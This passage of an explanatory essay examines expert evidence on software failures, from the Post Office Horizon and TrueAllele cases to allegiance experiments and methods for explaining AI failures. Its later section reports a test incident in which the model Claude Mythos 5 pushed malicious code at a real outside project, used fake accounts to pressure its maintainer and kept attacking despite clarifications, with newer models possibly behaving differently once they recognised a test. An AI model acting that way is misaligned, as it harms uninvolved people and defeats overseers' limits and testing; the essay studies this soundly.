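In 2012 the Post Office commissioned a general statement from Jenkins about Horizon's reliability and used it as the basis for his evidence in several prosecutions. The statement included a sentence saying he understood that his role was to assist the court. His lawyers say a barrister working for the Post Office is understood to have written that sentence. Duncan Atkinson, a barrister who reviewed the prosecutions for the inquiry, said the sentence did not meet the requirements for an expert's report. He called the Post Office's dealings with Jenkins that year the "antithesis" of how a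 prosecutor should instruct an expert.

The submissions argue Jenkins's case, but this part relies largely on documents and other people's testimony. A Post Office lawyer's handwritten note from 2013 records the belief that nobody had ever advised Jenkins of his duties. The submissions also cite an email of June 2010 in which Jenkins insisted, against a colleague's view, that Fujitsu tell the Post Office about duplicated records in data it supplied for prosecutions. That email is hard to reconcile with the idea that he hid every problem to protect his employer.

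Ignorance of an expert's duties explains why Jenkins's statements lacked declarations better than it explains why they left out known faults. In his general statement of 2012, Jenkins said he believed Horizon accurately recorded the data entered into it, although he already knew of faults that had produced wrong accounts. His lawyers reply that the Post Office also knew about the faults and that the law made the prosecutor responsible for disclosing them. If they are right, the Post Office bears much of the blame, but the defendants and the courts still received an incomplete opinion.

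The inquiry has not yet published findings on any of this. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, deals with the harm to operators and their compensation. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, it also found that Fujitsu employees knew of "bugs, errors and defects" in Horizon. The inquiry's chair, Williams (2026), wrote in his July *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes were still some months from completion. He had sent warning letters to those he proposed to criticise in the second and third volumes, and they may respond before he decides what to publish. He has not named them publicly.

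Police are also investigating. They had interviewed 13 of 53 people of interest under caution by May 2026 and aim to send files to prosecutors by early 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

### The presumption that computers work

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence that it was not (UK government, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). From 1984, a party relying on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly, but Parliament repealed this requirement in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission.

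Critics say the presumption in effect reverses the burden of proof, because the defendant must find evidence of a fault in a system that somebody else controls. It may not have decided the Horizon cases directly. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* reports no known case against an operator in which anyone cited it. But Misra was in much the same position in practice at her trial, because the prosecution relied on Horizon's general reliability and her expert had to suggest what might have gone wrong.

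In March 2026 the House of Lords debated an amendment to abolish the presumption. According to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), the amendment would have made computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot, a longstanding campaigner for the operators, said a minister had told him that France, Germany and India all make stricter demands of computer evidence. He added that their criminal courts had not ground to a halt. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister, who preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure.

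The committee that writes those rules approved draft amendments in May for ministers to discuss with the peers. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern that requiring proof in every case that a computer had worked correctly could have severe consequences. The concern is reasonable, because almost every prosecution now includes some computer record, such as a phone bill or a time stamp, and most of these records are uncontroversial. But the draft deals with compliance with existing hearsay law, and Arbuthnot had already complained in the debate that the minister's approach would leave the presumption in place.

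According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how a person harmed by a computer error could make a case "without having proper access to the system". She also worried about AI systems that produce plausible but false information. Suppose the log in the records case showed that the deletion command came from a clinic receptionist's account, and prosecutors charged her with destroying the records. If the agent had been using her account, she would need evidence of that to displace the presumption, and the evidence would be on the deployer's and the developer's computers. If an employee of the developer testified that the log was reliable, the receptionist would have almost no means of testing that opinion.

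### TrueAllele and its creator

Mark Perlin created TrueAllele and founded Cybergenetics, the company that sells it. The program analyses samples that may contain several people's DNA, or too little DNA for an ordinary comparison. Its result is a likelihood ratio:

$$LR = \frac{\text{probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed}}{\text{probability of the DNA data if an unrelated person did instead}}$$

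A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect's DNA is in the sample than if it is not. This does not make the odds of guilt 1,000 to 1, because those odds also depend on the other evidence and on possible innocent reasons for the DNA to be there.

In California, prosecutors charged Martell Chubbs with a murder committed in 1977. One laboratory estimated that about 1 in 10,000 African Americans would have the DNA profile it had found. A program called TrueAllele calculated that a match to Chubbs was 1.62 quintillion (1.62 billion billion) times more probable than a coincidental match to an unrelated Black person. The defence asked for the program's source code to find out how it had produced such a large number.

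In *Chubbs* (2015), the California Court of Appeal refused to give the defence access to TrueAllele's source code. It reasoned that the defence expert had shown that she understood the program's method, which patents and published articles described, and that this undercut her claim to need the code. It also considered existing testimony and validation studies sufficient for assessing the program's reliability. Cen and colleagues point out that much of that evidence came from TrueAllele's developer, Perlin, who had a financial interest in the program and testified for the prosecution.

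A New Jersey appeals court reached the opposite conclusion in *Pickett* (2021), a case about DNA from a gun and a ski mask. It noted that Perlin had written six of the seven peer-reviewed validation studies before it. The seventh acknowledged his professional involvement. The court considered it circular to use the developer's own studies as grounds for refusing the independent access that might rebut them. It required the prosecution to provide the source code under a protective order.

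Both courts were applying a test of whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts a method. But the defence in *Pickett* had an advantage because it could point to FST, a similar program that New York City's medical examiner had developed. A federal court had ordered the release of FST's code in 2016, and a review found that the program left some DNA locations out of its calculation when they carried little information. The published method did not mention this step, which people later showed could overstate the evidence against a suspect.

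For example, suppose three locations have likelihood ratios of 100, 50 and 0.5, which the program multiplies to get 2,500. The third location slightly favours the suspect. If the program drops it, the result doubles to 5,000, and an expert who knows only the general method has no reason to suspect an error. Similarly, a description of how Monday's update was supposed to change the agent would not show whether it did so.

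The argument for the *Chubbs* decision is that testing a program can reveal more about its accuracy than reading its code. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and the defence in *Pickett* estimated that a reviewer would need about eight and a half years to read them at ten lines an hour. A laboratory can instead prepare samples from known people and count how often the program gets them wrong. This works well if independent laboratories choose the samples, but a developer choosing them may unintentionally leave out the difficult mixtures. In 2016, a council of scientists advising the US president called for more evaluation of such programs by people who had not developed them.

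Conditions on access can also make it nearly useless. Cybergenetics had offered to let the defence expert in *Pickett* read the code on a company-controlled computer and take handwritten notes. The expert would have had to accept liability for $1 million if confidential material leaked. Few independent experts would take that risk for an ordinary criminal case.

*Pickett* remains an exception. Courts kept the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA program, closed in 21 of 24 disputes, and Cen and colleagues found that this pattern held whichever standard of admissibility applied. The count shows that judges usually accepted the developer's account of why no one else needed to examine the code, but it covers only one product and does not show that TrueAllele gave a wrong answer in any of the cases.

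The Wisconsin Supreme Court tried a compromise in *Loomis* (2016) over a proprietary program that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes. The court let judges use the program's score at sentencing, although the defendant could not see how it was calculated. But the court required a written warning that the program was proprietary and that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population. A judge who reads the warning has reason to doubt the scores but cannot tell whether a particular score is too high.

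### An Anthropic employee's declaration

Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, alleging that it used their song lyrics without permission to train Claude. The publishers wanted a sample of users' prompts and Claude's answers to see how often the model reproduced lyrics. Anthropic argued for a smaller sample and, in April 2025, supported its position with a written declaration from Olivia Chen, one of its data scientists.

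The sample size mattered because exchanges containing the publishers' lyrics were probably rare. If they made up one in 10,000, a sample of a million would include about 100 and give an estimate of their frequency accurate to within roughly 20 per cent. A sample of five million would include about 500 and reduce the margin of error to roughly 9 per cent. Anyone with statistical training can check this kind of opinion, so Chen's employment gave her little advantage over the publishers' experts on this point.

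Her declaration cited an article in the journal *The American Statistician*. At a hearing in May, the publishers' lawyer said that no such article existed, and that he had checked with the journal and one of the supposed authors. Anthropic's outside lawyers replied that the article was real but the citation was wrong. A lawyer at the firm had given Claude a link to the article and asked for a formatted citation. Claude returned the correct journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors. The lawyers' check missed this, along with some wording errors that Claude had introduced into other citations. They called it an honest mistake and said they had added more levels of review.

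Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen described the citation as a plain case of AI hallucination. She struck only the paragraph of the declaration that relied on the article, but found that the error damaged the credibility of the whole declaration. She said this was a factor in her decision on the sample, and ordered Anthropic to produce five million prompts with their answers.

If the lawyers' explanation is right, the false title and authors came from their formatting of the citation, not from Chen or her loyalty to her employer. The same error could have ended up in an independent expert's declaration. But a witness who signs a declaration vouches for its contents, and a judge who finds an invented title in it has good reason to question the claims that are harder to check.

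### What caused the failures

All three witnesses had a tie to the company whose system was in question, but other problems contributed more clearly to what went wrong.

| | Jenkins in Misra's trial | Perlin in the TrueAllele cases | Chen in *Concord* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tie** | Employee of the developer, and felt part of the prosecution team | Founder with a financial interest in the program | Employee of the developer |
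| **Ignorance of duties** | Yes, by his own account and a Post Office lawyer's note | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| **Missing disclosure** | Known faults and fault reports | Source code, until a court ordered it in *Pickett* | None that affected the citation |
| **Informed opponent** | An expert without the fault reports | An expert without the code | Lawyers who found the error within two weeks |

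A rule against employees as experts would have kept Jenkins's opinions out of Misra's trial. But the Post Office could have hired an independent engineer, asked the same narrow questions and withheld the same fault reports. That engineer might have been less willing to accept the arrangement, or might have known less than Jenkins and never heard of the lost transactions that made him reluctant.

Proper instructions would probably have helped more. If Jenkins had known that an expert must state material facts that weigh against his own opinion, he might have put his concern about known problems in his statement instead of an internal email. Instructions would not have helped in the TrueAllele cases, where the published studies already disclosed Perlin's financial interest but the defence lacked the means to check whether it had affected his work.

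Disclosure to a competent opponent would have addressed the main weakness in both the Horizon and TrueAllele cases. The publishers could expose the error in Chen's declaration because the journal was public and they had lawyers with time to check it. McLachlan had the skill to examine Horizon but lacked the records, and most defendants facing TrueAllele results had to argue about a program their experts could not inspect.

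Bias is the hardest cause to isolate. Nobody knows what Jenkins would have written if Misra's lawyers had employed him, or how Perlin would have chosen his test samples if he had not owned the product. The cases are well known because something went wrong or somebody fought over access, so they also cannot show how often employees give sound evidence, as Donaldson apparently did at Sellafield. Researchers can better isolate the effect of bias with experiments in which experts assess the same evidence for different sides.

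Before relying on the developer's safety researcher in the records case, a court could ask for the exact question she was given and every draft of her answer that the company's lawyers had changed, if privilege allowed. It could also ask whether she had searched the developer's fault reports for wrongful deletions or only examined the clinics' logs. If she had examined only the logs, she could say that she had found no fault in them, but not that the developer knew of none.

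## What experiments show about payment and loyalty

Researchers can test whether working for one side changes an expert's conclusions by giving many experts the same evidence and randomly assigning each to a side. If the two groups reach different conclusions, neither the evidence nor the lawyers' choice of witness can explain the difference. Nobody can run this test on a single past case, such as Seema Misra's trial, to see whether the Fujitsu engineer would have written the same statement if he had worked for her side.

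### The same files for both sides

Psychologists call the tendency of experts to favour the side that retained them **adversarial allegiance**. Most of the early evidence came from real cases, where lawyers might have hired people who already agreed with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that evidence from such cases can show this tendency but not its cause.

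In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Daniel Murrie, Marcus Boccaccini and colleagues ruled out any effect from lawyers choosing their own experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts trained on two common risk measures and returned three weeks later to meet a lawyer. He told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and talked to them for 15 minutes. The experts then scored three or four files at $100 per file. Only four experts guessed that they were being deceived.

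On the first measure, the PCL-R, the examiner rates 20 traits and behaviours, such as lack of remorse, for a total of up to 40 points. The second, the Static-99R, totals points for ten facts that are mostly on record, such as the offender's age and earlier convictions.

On the PCL-R, the experts who thought they worked for the prosecution gave average scores about three points higher on all three main files. The largest gap on any file was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap that size means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would outscore a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, instead of the 50 per cent expected with no gap. In 29 per cent of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher, which ordinary scoring error should produce in less than 3 per cent of pairs.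 Six points can matter a great deal, because evaluators commonly treat a score of 30 or above as a sign that the offender is dangerous.

Scores on the Static-99R differed less between the two sides. The blog post *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools depends on which side they believe has hired them* (2013) reports that the gap was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. Palo Alto University attributes the difference between the tools to the PCL-R's reliance on the examiner's own judgement.

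Opinions about AI systems also vary in how much judgement they require. Two experts who agree on the test tasks and on what counts as a wrongful deletion should get similar counts from 10,000 runs of a model, whoever hired them. Deciding whether normal testing would have caught the fault requires far more judgement, so a court should expect more allegiance in the answers.

Both groups received the same fee, so its size cannot explain the gap between them. The experiment does not show whether the gap came from the lawyer's talk, the hope of more work or a feeling of being on a team. It also had no neutral group for comparison, so nobody can tell which group's scores shifted, or how far either group was from the right score. No opposing expert or lawyer challenged the scores, as would happen in court. The gap is an average, so it is weak evidence about any one expert.

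Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants the results. Most still thought the problem lay with someone else. Public employees suspected private practitioners, and experienced experts suspected newcomers. A safety researcher's sincere assurance that her employer has not influenced her is therefore weak evidence.

### Choosing and presenting the evidence

Experts can also favour one side when they select evidence. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 German psychologists and psychology students the same ambiguous summary of a child abuse case. Each participant first read a letter and the notes of a phone call from the party supposedly retaining them (the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court). They then rated the credibility of the allegation from 0 to 100 and listed the evidence that influenced them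 most.

The average rating was about 20 for participants working for the defence and 27 for those working for the victim's lawyer. The effect of the retaining party on ratings fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.060). The researchers also scored each list of evidence from −1, if everything favoured the defence, to +1, if everything favoured the victim. The lists averaged about −0.88 for the defence's experts and −0.69 for the victim's, and this difference was just significant (p = 0.047). The two results are almost equally strong, so they don't show that allegiance affects the choice of evidence but not the final opinion. Both are modest evidence of a small effect. More than half the participants were still students, and the sample was smaller than the planned 206.

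The experiment also tested a remedy, a method from intelligence analysis. Half the participants listed the evidence in a table, marked whether each item fitted each possible explanation, and preferred the explanation with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to either measure. A similar table for the deleted records would help the other side see how an expert had reasoned, but a court should not assume it had made her impartial.

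Earlier experiments on credibility assessments gave mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert report that one team produced allegiance with letters from the two sides, but another team using the same materials did not. A third study found allegiance mainly where the evidence was ambiguous, which is somewhat reassuring about clear failures, such as an agent whose log shows it following an instruction to delete everything.

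Experts who agree on a result can still present it differently. A survey described in Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance Appears Evident in Static-99R Score Reporting and Interpretation* found that evaluators who worked for the defence preferred to report five-year reoffending rates with their margins of error, while those who worked for the prosecution preferred ten-year rates and comparisons with high-risk offenders. In the records case, wrongful deletions rose from 2 to 40 in 10,000 runs. The developer's expert could accurately write that the new version made no wrongful deletions in 99.6 per cent of runs, and the clinics' expert could just as accurately write that wrongful deletions had become 20 times as common.

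### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed auditors' incentives rather than their beliefs about whose side they were on. Factories there with high pollution potential hired and paid their own auditors, who took readings three times a year and reported to the regulator. On paper, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

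*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards had largely failed. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that would typically have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Working with the regulator, the researchers randomly put about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years:

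1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the fee depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

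Near the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants under the old rules, which made it possible to compare the two systems.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | According to the auditors | According to the engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | About 85% | About 56% |
| New rules | About 67% | About 62% |

The gap between auditors and engineers fell from 29 percentage points to about 5, so the new rules removed roughly 80 per cent of the false reports of compliance. Some false reporting continued, as auditors under the new rules still reported suspiciously many airborne dust readings just below the limit.

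Plants under the new rules responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the others. A few extreme readings at plants under the old rules account for part of this difference, and capping them reduces the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The reduction came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. The share of readings within the limit barely changed. Honest audits therefore seem to change companies' conduct mainly where somebody will act on a bad result.

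#### Which part of the reform worked

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the comparison tests them only as a package. It cannot show how much the central pool or the repeat readings would have achieved without the other. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business. Without repeat readings, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a payment from the plant.

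Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new ones, so the results do not depend on better auditors having joined the scheme. Reported pollution also jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began. But all the plants under the new rules got that change at once, so something else at that time could have caused the jump.

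Proposals for pooled funding of AI verification organisations would adopt the second change and part of the first, since a committee would choose the assessor. The Gujarat results support such proposals only if someone also repeats a sample of the assessments. Repeating assessments would be harder for AI, because the engineers in Gujarat measured the same pollutants in the same way as the auditors, whereas a second AI evaluator might use different test tasks and reach a different but equally defensible result.

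The misconduct in Gujarat was also cruder than the bias Murrie and colleagues found. Auditors who invent readings know they are doing it and can stop if they expect to be caught. Repeat checks may do less to correct experts who sincerely believe they are impartial, although the checks could reveal that the experts' results all err in one direction.

### What examiners know before they start

An expert with no tie to either side can still be swayed by what someone tells her about the case. The psychologist Itiel Dror and a colleague gave fingerprint examiners pairs of prints that the same examiners had judged before, but this time told them something about the case, such as that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025) reports that the examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgements.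 Only six examiners took part, but a later review, cited in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025), counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found an influence of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

The study closest to an AI investigation concerns computer evidence. Scottish Legal News' *Study reveals worrying biases of forensics experts* reports that Nina Sunde and Dror gave 53 digital forensic examiners from eight countries the same hard drive. Some examiners learned only basic facts about the case. Others heard that the suspect had confessed, that she had a strong motive, or that the police thought someone had framed her. Examiners who believed she might be innocent found the least incriminating evidence, and those who had heard about a motive found the most. Forensic Magazine's *Study Suggests Digital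 Forensic Experts are Prone to Bias* adds that consistency between examiners was low. Two experts could therefore take different facts from the agent's log before they disagreed about what those facts meant.

Irrelevant information can markedly raise the risk of convicting an innocent person if it leads an examiner to declare a match on weaker evidence. *Science, evidence, law, and justice*, a 2023 overview, attributes this result to Bill Thompson's mathematical model of the forensic decision process. Thompson was replying to some forensic scientists' objection that context makes examiners more accurate because it gives them more information.

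An investigator of an AI failure needs the agent's instructions and permissions to reproduce what it did, but she can score test runs without knowing the developer's theory of the failure. A colleague could label the model's two versions A and B, so that whoever counts the wrongful deletions does not know which version is new. The investigator could then write down her first conclusions before reading anyone else's explanation.

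### Whether disclosure corrects for a conflict

Many rules for experts and auditors rely on disclosure because people who know about a conflict of interest are expected to allow for it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this assumption in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). People estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen the jar more closely, and some advisers earned more if the estimates were high. People who were told this generally did not discount the advice enough, and the disclosure could make the advice more biased.

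*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), by the same researchers, examines the reasons. Some advisers exaggerate because they expect the listener to discount their advice. Others feel that once they have given a warning, they may push their own interest.

An invented example shows how this could hurt a company's board. An expert paid by the developer privately thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that the update caused the deletion. If the board doesn't know who pays her, she says 60 per cent and the board believes her. If it does know, she feels free to say 50, and the board corrects this only to 55. Disclosing the payment therefore leaves the board 15 points from her real view instead of 10.

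Other experiments have found that disclosure helps, or that pressures such as feedback, sanctions and professional norms limit the damage. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. The psychologists in Murrie's experiment were not lying on purpose, so a listener who knew who had hired them would have had no obvious falsehood to look for. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, used coin jars again but gave the advisers reputations to protect. They conclude that compulsory disclosure can make the problem worse and may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

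Experts should still have to disclose their financial ties. In court, an opponent can act on a disclosure, and an expert who exaggerates may be exposed. A customer reading an auditor's list of conflicts is much more like the people in the experiment who guessed at coins. Rules that bar financial ties are therefore more useful in audits than in trials.

### Evaluators and employees

These experiments studied psychologists, forensic examiners, pollution auditors and volunteers, not AI evaluators. But AI evaluators face similar pressures when a developer pays them or controls what they may publish.

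Researchers could not measure the resulting bias by comparing developer-funded findings with independent ones alone. Evaluators working with a developer often have better access, so they might report more faults than outsiders even if they judged each one more leniently. Developers also choose which systems to have assessed, and might choose their safest ones.

A fairer test would copy Murrie's design. Researchers could give 90 qualified evaluators the same logs and the same two versions of an agent, one with a known fault planted in it. They would tell a third of the evaluators that the developer had hired them, a third that the clinics had, and a third that a court had. If the developer's group found the fault as often as the others but more often excused the testing that had missed it, the bias would lie in how they judged the testing rather than in their technical work. Comparing both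 sides with the court's group would show whether the developer's evaluators had been more lenient, the clinics' evaluators had been harsher, or both.

These findings are harder to apply to salaried staff, because most of this research concerns outsiders whom one side hires for a single job. Otzipka and Volbert list three ways in which allegiance can arise: a sense of belonging to a team, attention that narrows to the team's evidence, and dependence on its money. Employees belong to the team for years and depend on it for a salary. In the survey on reporting reoffending risk, evaluators employed by state agencies tended to report much as the prosecution's evaluators did. Employment may have created that allegiance, but people may also join agencies whose outlook they already share.

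Inside knowledge could reduce the effect of allegiance. If that effect is strongest where the evidence is ambiguous, an engineer who knows exactly what the update changed may have less room for bias on that question than an outsider who has to guess. Her knowledge would not protect her in the same way when she judged whether her colleagues had tested the update properly.

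## Can anyone reliably say why an AI system failed?

A well-qualified, independent expert can still be wrong because their method is weak. AI failures are hard to explain because a language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no single line of code contains the mistake. A model's output is also partly random, so the same agent may delete the records in one run but not in the next. Experts can still support some claims about a failure very well.

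| Claim | In the records case | Best evidence | How well experts can support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system did | The agent issued the deletion command | Its log, checked against the database's own record | Very well, if the records survive |
| How often it does so | It deletes the records in a certain share of reruns | Many reruns under Thursday's conditions | Well, for the conditions tested |
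| What makes it more or less likely | The update raised the risk | Reruns that differ only in the update | Well for the risk, less well for one past event |
| What internal process produced it | The model classed old files as clutter | Study of the model's internal activity, then experiments that alter it | Poorly or moderately |
| Whether it "intended" the result | The agent meant to destroy the records | Its conduct when circumstances change | Poorly, and only after someone defines "intended" |

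An ordinary sentence can combine a claim about what an AI system did with a claim about why it did it. In "The agent deleted the files because it thought they were obsolete," the log proves the deletion, but "because it thought" is a claim about an internal process and needs its own evidence. A lawyer questioning the expert should ask about each claim separately.

### A hundred reruns of Thursday night

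Suppose the clinics' expert has the logs and both versions of the model. She rebuilds the database as it stood a few minutes before the deletion, using invented patients, and runs each version from that point 100 times. The updated version deletes the records in 12 reruns and the old version in 3. Both rates are much higher than the 40 in 10,000 found on ordinary tasks, because every rerun starts from the situation that preceded the deletion.

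The difference is 9 percentage points. Chance alone could produce some of it, so the expert calculates a rough 95 per cent interval:

$$0.09 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.12 \times 0.88}{100} + \frac{0.03 \times 0.97}{100}} \approx 0.09 \pm 0.07$$

The update therefore raised the risk by somewhere between 2 and 16 points. The interval excludes zero, which is good evidence that the update made deletion more likely in this situation, though the increase may have been small.

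She can also estimate the share of such deletions that the update accounts for:

$$\frac{12 - 3}{12} = 75\%$$

The old version deleted the records 3 times in 100, so no more than about 3 of the updated version's 12 deletions would have happened anyway. If the reruns represent conditions on Thursday night, she can say that the deletion would probably not have happened without the update, which would meet the civil standard of more likely than not. Some US courts reason the same way about toxic chemicals. If exposure to a chemical more than doubles the rate of a disease, they conclude that it probably caused an exposed person's case.

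She should not say that she is 75 per cent certain. With so few deletions, the 95 per cent interval for the share runs from about 14 to 93 per cent, so the true figure could be below half. If she ran each version 1,000 times and found the same rates, the interval would narrow to between 63 and 83 per cent. More reruns would not help if any of these assumptions were wrong:

- The reruns reproduce the agent's instructions, permissions, tools and settings on Thursday.
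- The two versions differ only in the update. If the developer also changed the standing instructions it sends with every request, the reruns cannot separate the two.
- The expert applied the same definition of a wrongful deletion to both versions, and fixed it before counting.
- The starting point is fair to both versions.

The last assumption is easy to overlook. An agent on a long task writes notes to itself. If the updated model had written down a plan to clear out old files, the old version would start each rerun with that plan. It might then delete the records more often than if it had done the whole evening's work itself, and the expert would underestimate the update's effect.

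The 75 per cent also does not measure the developer's share of the blame. In the earlier comparison of both models with both sets of instructions, wrongful deletions rose to 40 in 10,000 only when the new model had the new instructions. Going back to the old model would have prevented 95 per cent of those deletions, and going back to the old instructions would have prevented 92.5 per cent. Both figures are correct even though they total more than 100 per cent, because most of the deletions happened only when both changes were present. The court decides how to divide responsibility between the developer and the deployer.

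### Two accounts of one incident

Investigators used reruns of this kind after a test in July 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well AI models could attack a simulated network. During the test, Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project outside the simulation. It used fake accounts to press the maintainer, the person who runs the project, to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

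The records showed what the model had done but not why. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of the model's 43 runs. In August, the UK AISI was still unsure when the model had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

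On October 23 Anthropic and the institute published separate analyses. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AISI, 2026) summarises the institute's work, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. When a transcript grows too long, the agent's software summarises its earlier work. The researchers took one of these summaries from just before the model submitted the code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue with simulated tools, or stopped and asked it whether an attack would do harm.

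With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every rerun the researchers observed, even with all 16 clarifications. When they also added a section forbidding the attack, it continued in 3 of 25 reruns.

Anthropic's replays seem at first to contradict this. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of them, but in only 13 per cent when researchers had edited its notes to warn that real people could be hurt. Once an attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2 per cent of replays, and in 5 per cent when researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real. Anthropic called this "momentum" and thought the model's own progress notes had made its plan look already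 approved.

The two results are probably consistent, because the institute intervened when the model was about to submit the code, whereas Anthropic's successful warning came before the attack began. The wording may also matter, since the institute's clarifications mostly supplied facts and only its explicit prohibition had a large effect. An expert who had run only one of these experiments could have told a court, with good data, either that information about real victims made a great difference or that it made none.

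#### Where the accounts agree and differ

Both organisations found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0 to 13 per cent of Anthropic's replays. Both organisations also thought the model was trying to finish its assigned task and had no separate aim, although the institute added that such motives are difficult to analyse. Their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently, because they shared and discussed their findings along the way. The institute is giving METR the transcripts for an independent review.

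Anthropic and the institute differ on why newer models did better in 100 simulated scenarios that the institute built to resemble the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and the newer Opus 5.5 in none. Anthropic suggested that improved training may have helped, while the institute could not rule out that the newer models had recognised a test and behaved accordingly (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). In only 2 per cent of runs, Mythos 5 mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its conduct, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Training and awareness of being tested changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

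Two AI systems can also have a failure rate of zero for different reasons. Neither Opus 5.5 nor OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ever delivered an attack. In their written reasoning, GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because of practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of bounds. If that reasoning reflects why they held back, GPT-5.5 might attack when the obstacles are smaller.

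#### What the replays could not show

The replays did not recreate the incident exactly. The original summary had described real people in terms that suggested they were simulated, and the institute's researchers replaced this language with neutral wording before running any experiments. Their results therefore show how the model acts on an accurate summary, which makes its persistence more striking, but they do not measure how much the misleading words contributed in July. Simulated tools are another problem, because a model may notice that they are not real. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89 per cent of runs in the 100 scenarios that its tools were returning invented results, so the researchers left it out of their main analysis of the incident.

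An experiment can also identify only the causes that investigators vary. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking. XenoSpectrum reports that the instructions for some of its challenges mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, and that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of 10 runs with such instructions. Järviniemi and colleagues call secure test environments essential but limit their report to the model's behaviour. Without internet access the attack could not have reached anyone, so the institute's choices were also a cause.

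Anthropic's explanation of a separate set of incidents changed over the summer. In July, according to Forkast, the company described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. Anthropic's September analysis found that Mythos 5's reasoning had been biased towards treating real targets as simulated, Järviniemi and colleagues report. The operational mistake had happened, but the later analysis showed that it did not fully explain the incidents, so a court that heard the developer's staff in July would have received an incomplete explanation.

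### Asking the model why it did it

The quickest way to get an explanation from an AI agent is to ask it. Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which researchers call a chain of thought. If the agent had written "these files are old, so I will remove them" just before the deletion, the note would be useful evidence because it would show what text came before the command and suggest experiments, such as changing the dates on the files. It would not prove that the age of the files caused the deletion.

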